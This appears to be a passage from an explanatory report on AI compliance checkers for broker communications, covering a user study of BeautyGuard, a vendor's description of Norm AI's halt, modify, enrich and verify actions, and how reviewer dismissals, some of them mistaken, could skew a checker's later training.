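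The same six people then evaluated the software. They liked having it collect and organise information, but one IT expert warned against "decision-driving recommendations", and a legal expert wanted people to review the AI's output regularly. These concerns are compatible with their request for corrections if the software offers each correction as an option and leaves the decision to the reviewer. The flag for the 8% email should therefore show the suggested sentence beside the draft, with no choice selected in advance.

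BeautyGuard scored 77.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, above the average of 68 that Li and colleagues cite. But they reworded every question as a positive statement, which makes the comparison unreliable. The six participants had also helped shape the design, and one member of the research team works for L'Oréal China. The study didn't measure whether BeautyGuard helped anyone find more violations or decide faster.

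### How one commercial product returns its findings

Norm AI sells a checker for regulated firms. According to the vendor's own account in Norm Ai's *Supervisory AI*, it evaluates AI outputs and actions against laws, including FINRA and SEC rules, and company policies. Each evaluation returns one of four actions:

- **Halt** stops an interaction that breaks a rule.
- **Modify** changes the output to make it comply.
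- **Enrich** adds a required disclosure.
- **Verify** confirms the output against regulatory sources and returns a record.

Each result comes with citations, a rationale and a record for auditors. Compliance staff see the findings on dashboards, and the vendor uses data from their triage to inform later monitoring. The product can check outputs live or afterwards. The vendor gives no accuracy figures in this account.

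A broker that bought such a product would have to decide which actions the product may take on its own. Adding a missing disclosure to a routine chatbot reply may be safe to automate. If the product modified the 8% email, a principal would still have to approve the new version.

### Learning from reviewers' decisions

The builder can learn from reviewers' decisions where the checker goes wrong, especially if reviewers give a reason for each one. For example, if reviewers dismiss 40 of 50 flags for missing risk information because the warning was in the email's footer, the builder can fix the fault by giving the checker the footer, without retraining. If reviewers often dismiss a flag because the text says that something is not promised, the builder can add such texts to the prompt as examples. Each change needs the usual approval and retest.

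A dismissal doesn't prove that the checker was wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Beck and colleagues warn that when people's mistakes go into training data, the next model can learn them.

This could happen at the broker. Of the 90 violations flagged each day, reviewers who catch 80% uphold 72 and wrongly dismiss 18. They also correctly dismiss 495 false alarms. The 18 mistakes are only 3.5% of all dismissals, but they are a fifth of the violations the checker found. A model trained to treat all 513 dismissed messages as compliant could stop flagging violations like those 18. Reviewers would then uphold a larger share of its flags, and the checker would appear to have improved. Another expert should review at least a sample of the dismissals, and all those involving serious harm, before the builder uses them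 for training.

Reviewers who judge all 585 flagged messages correctly will still miss the ten violations among the 9,415 messages that the checker passed. If the checker never recognises "whatever the markets do" as a promise, it will never flag the phrase for review. The builder can find such gaps only from other evidence, such as customer complaints, known violations added to the checker's input, and a random sample of the messages the checker passed.
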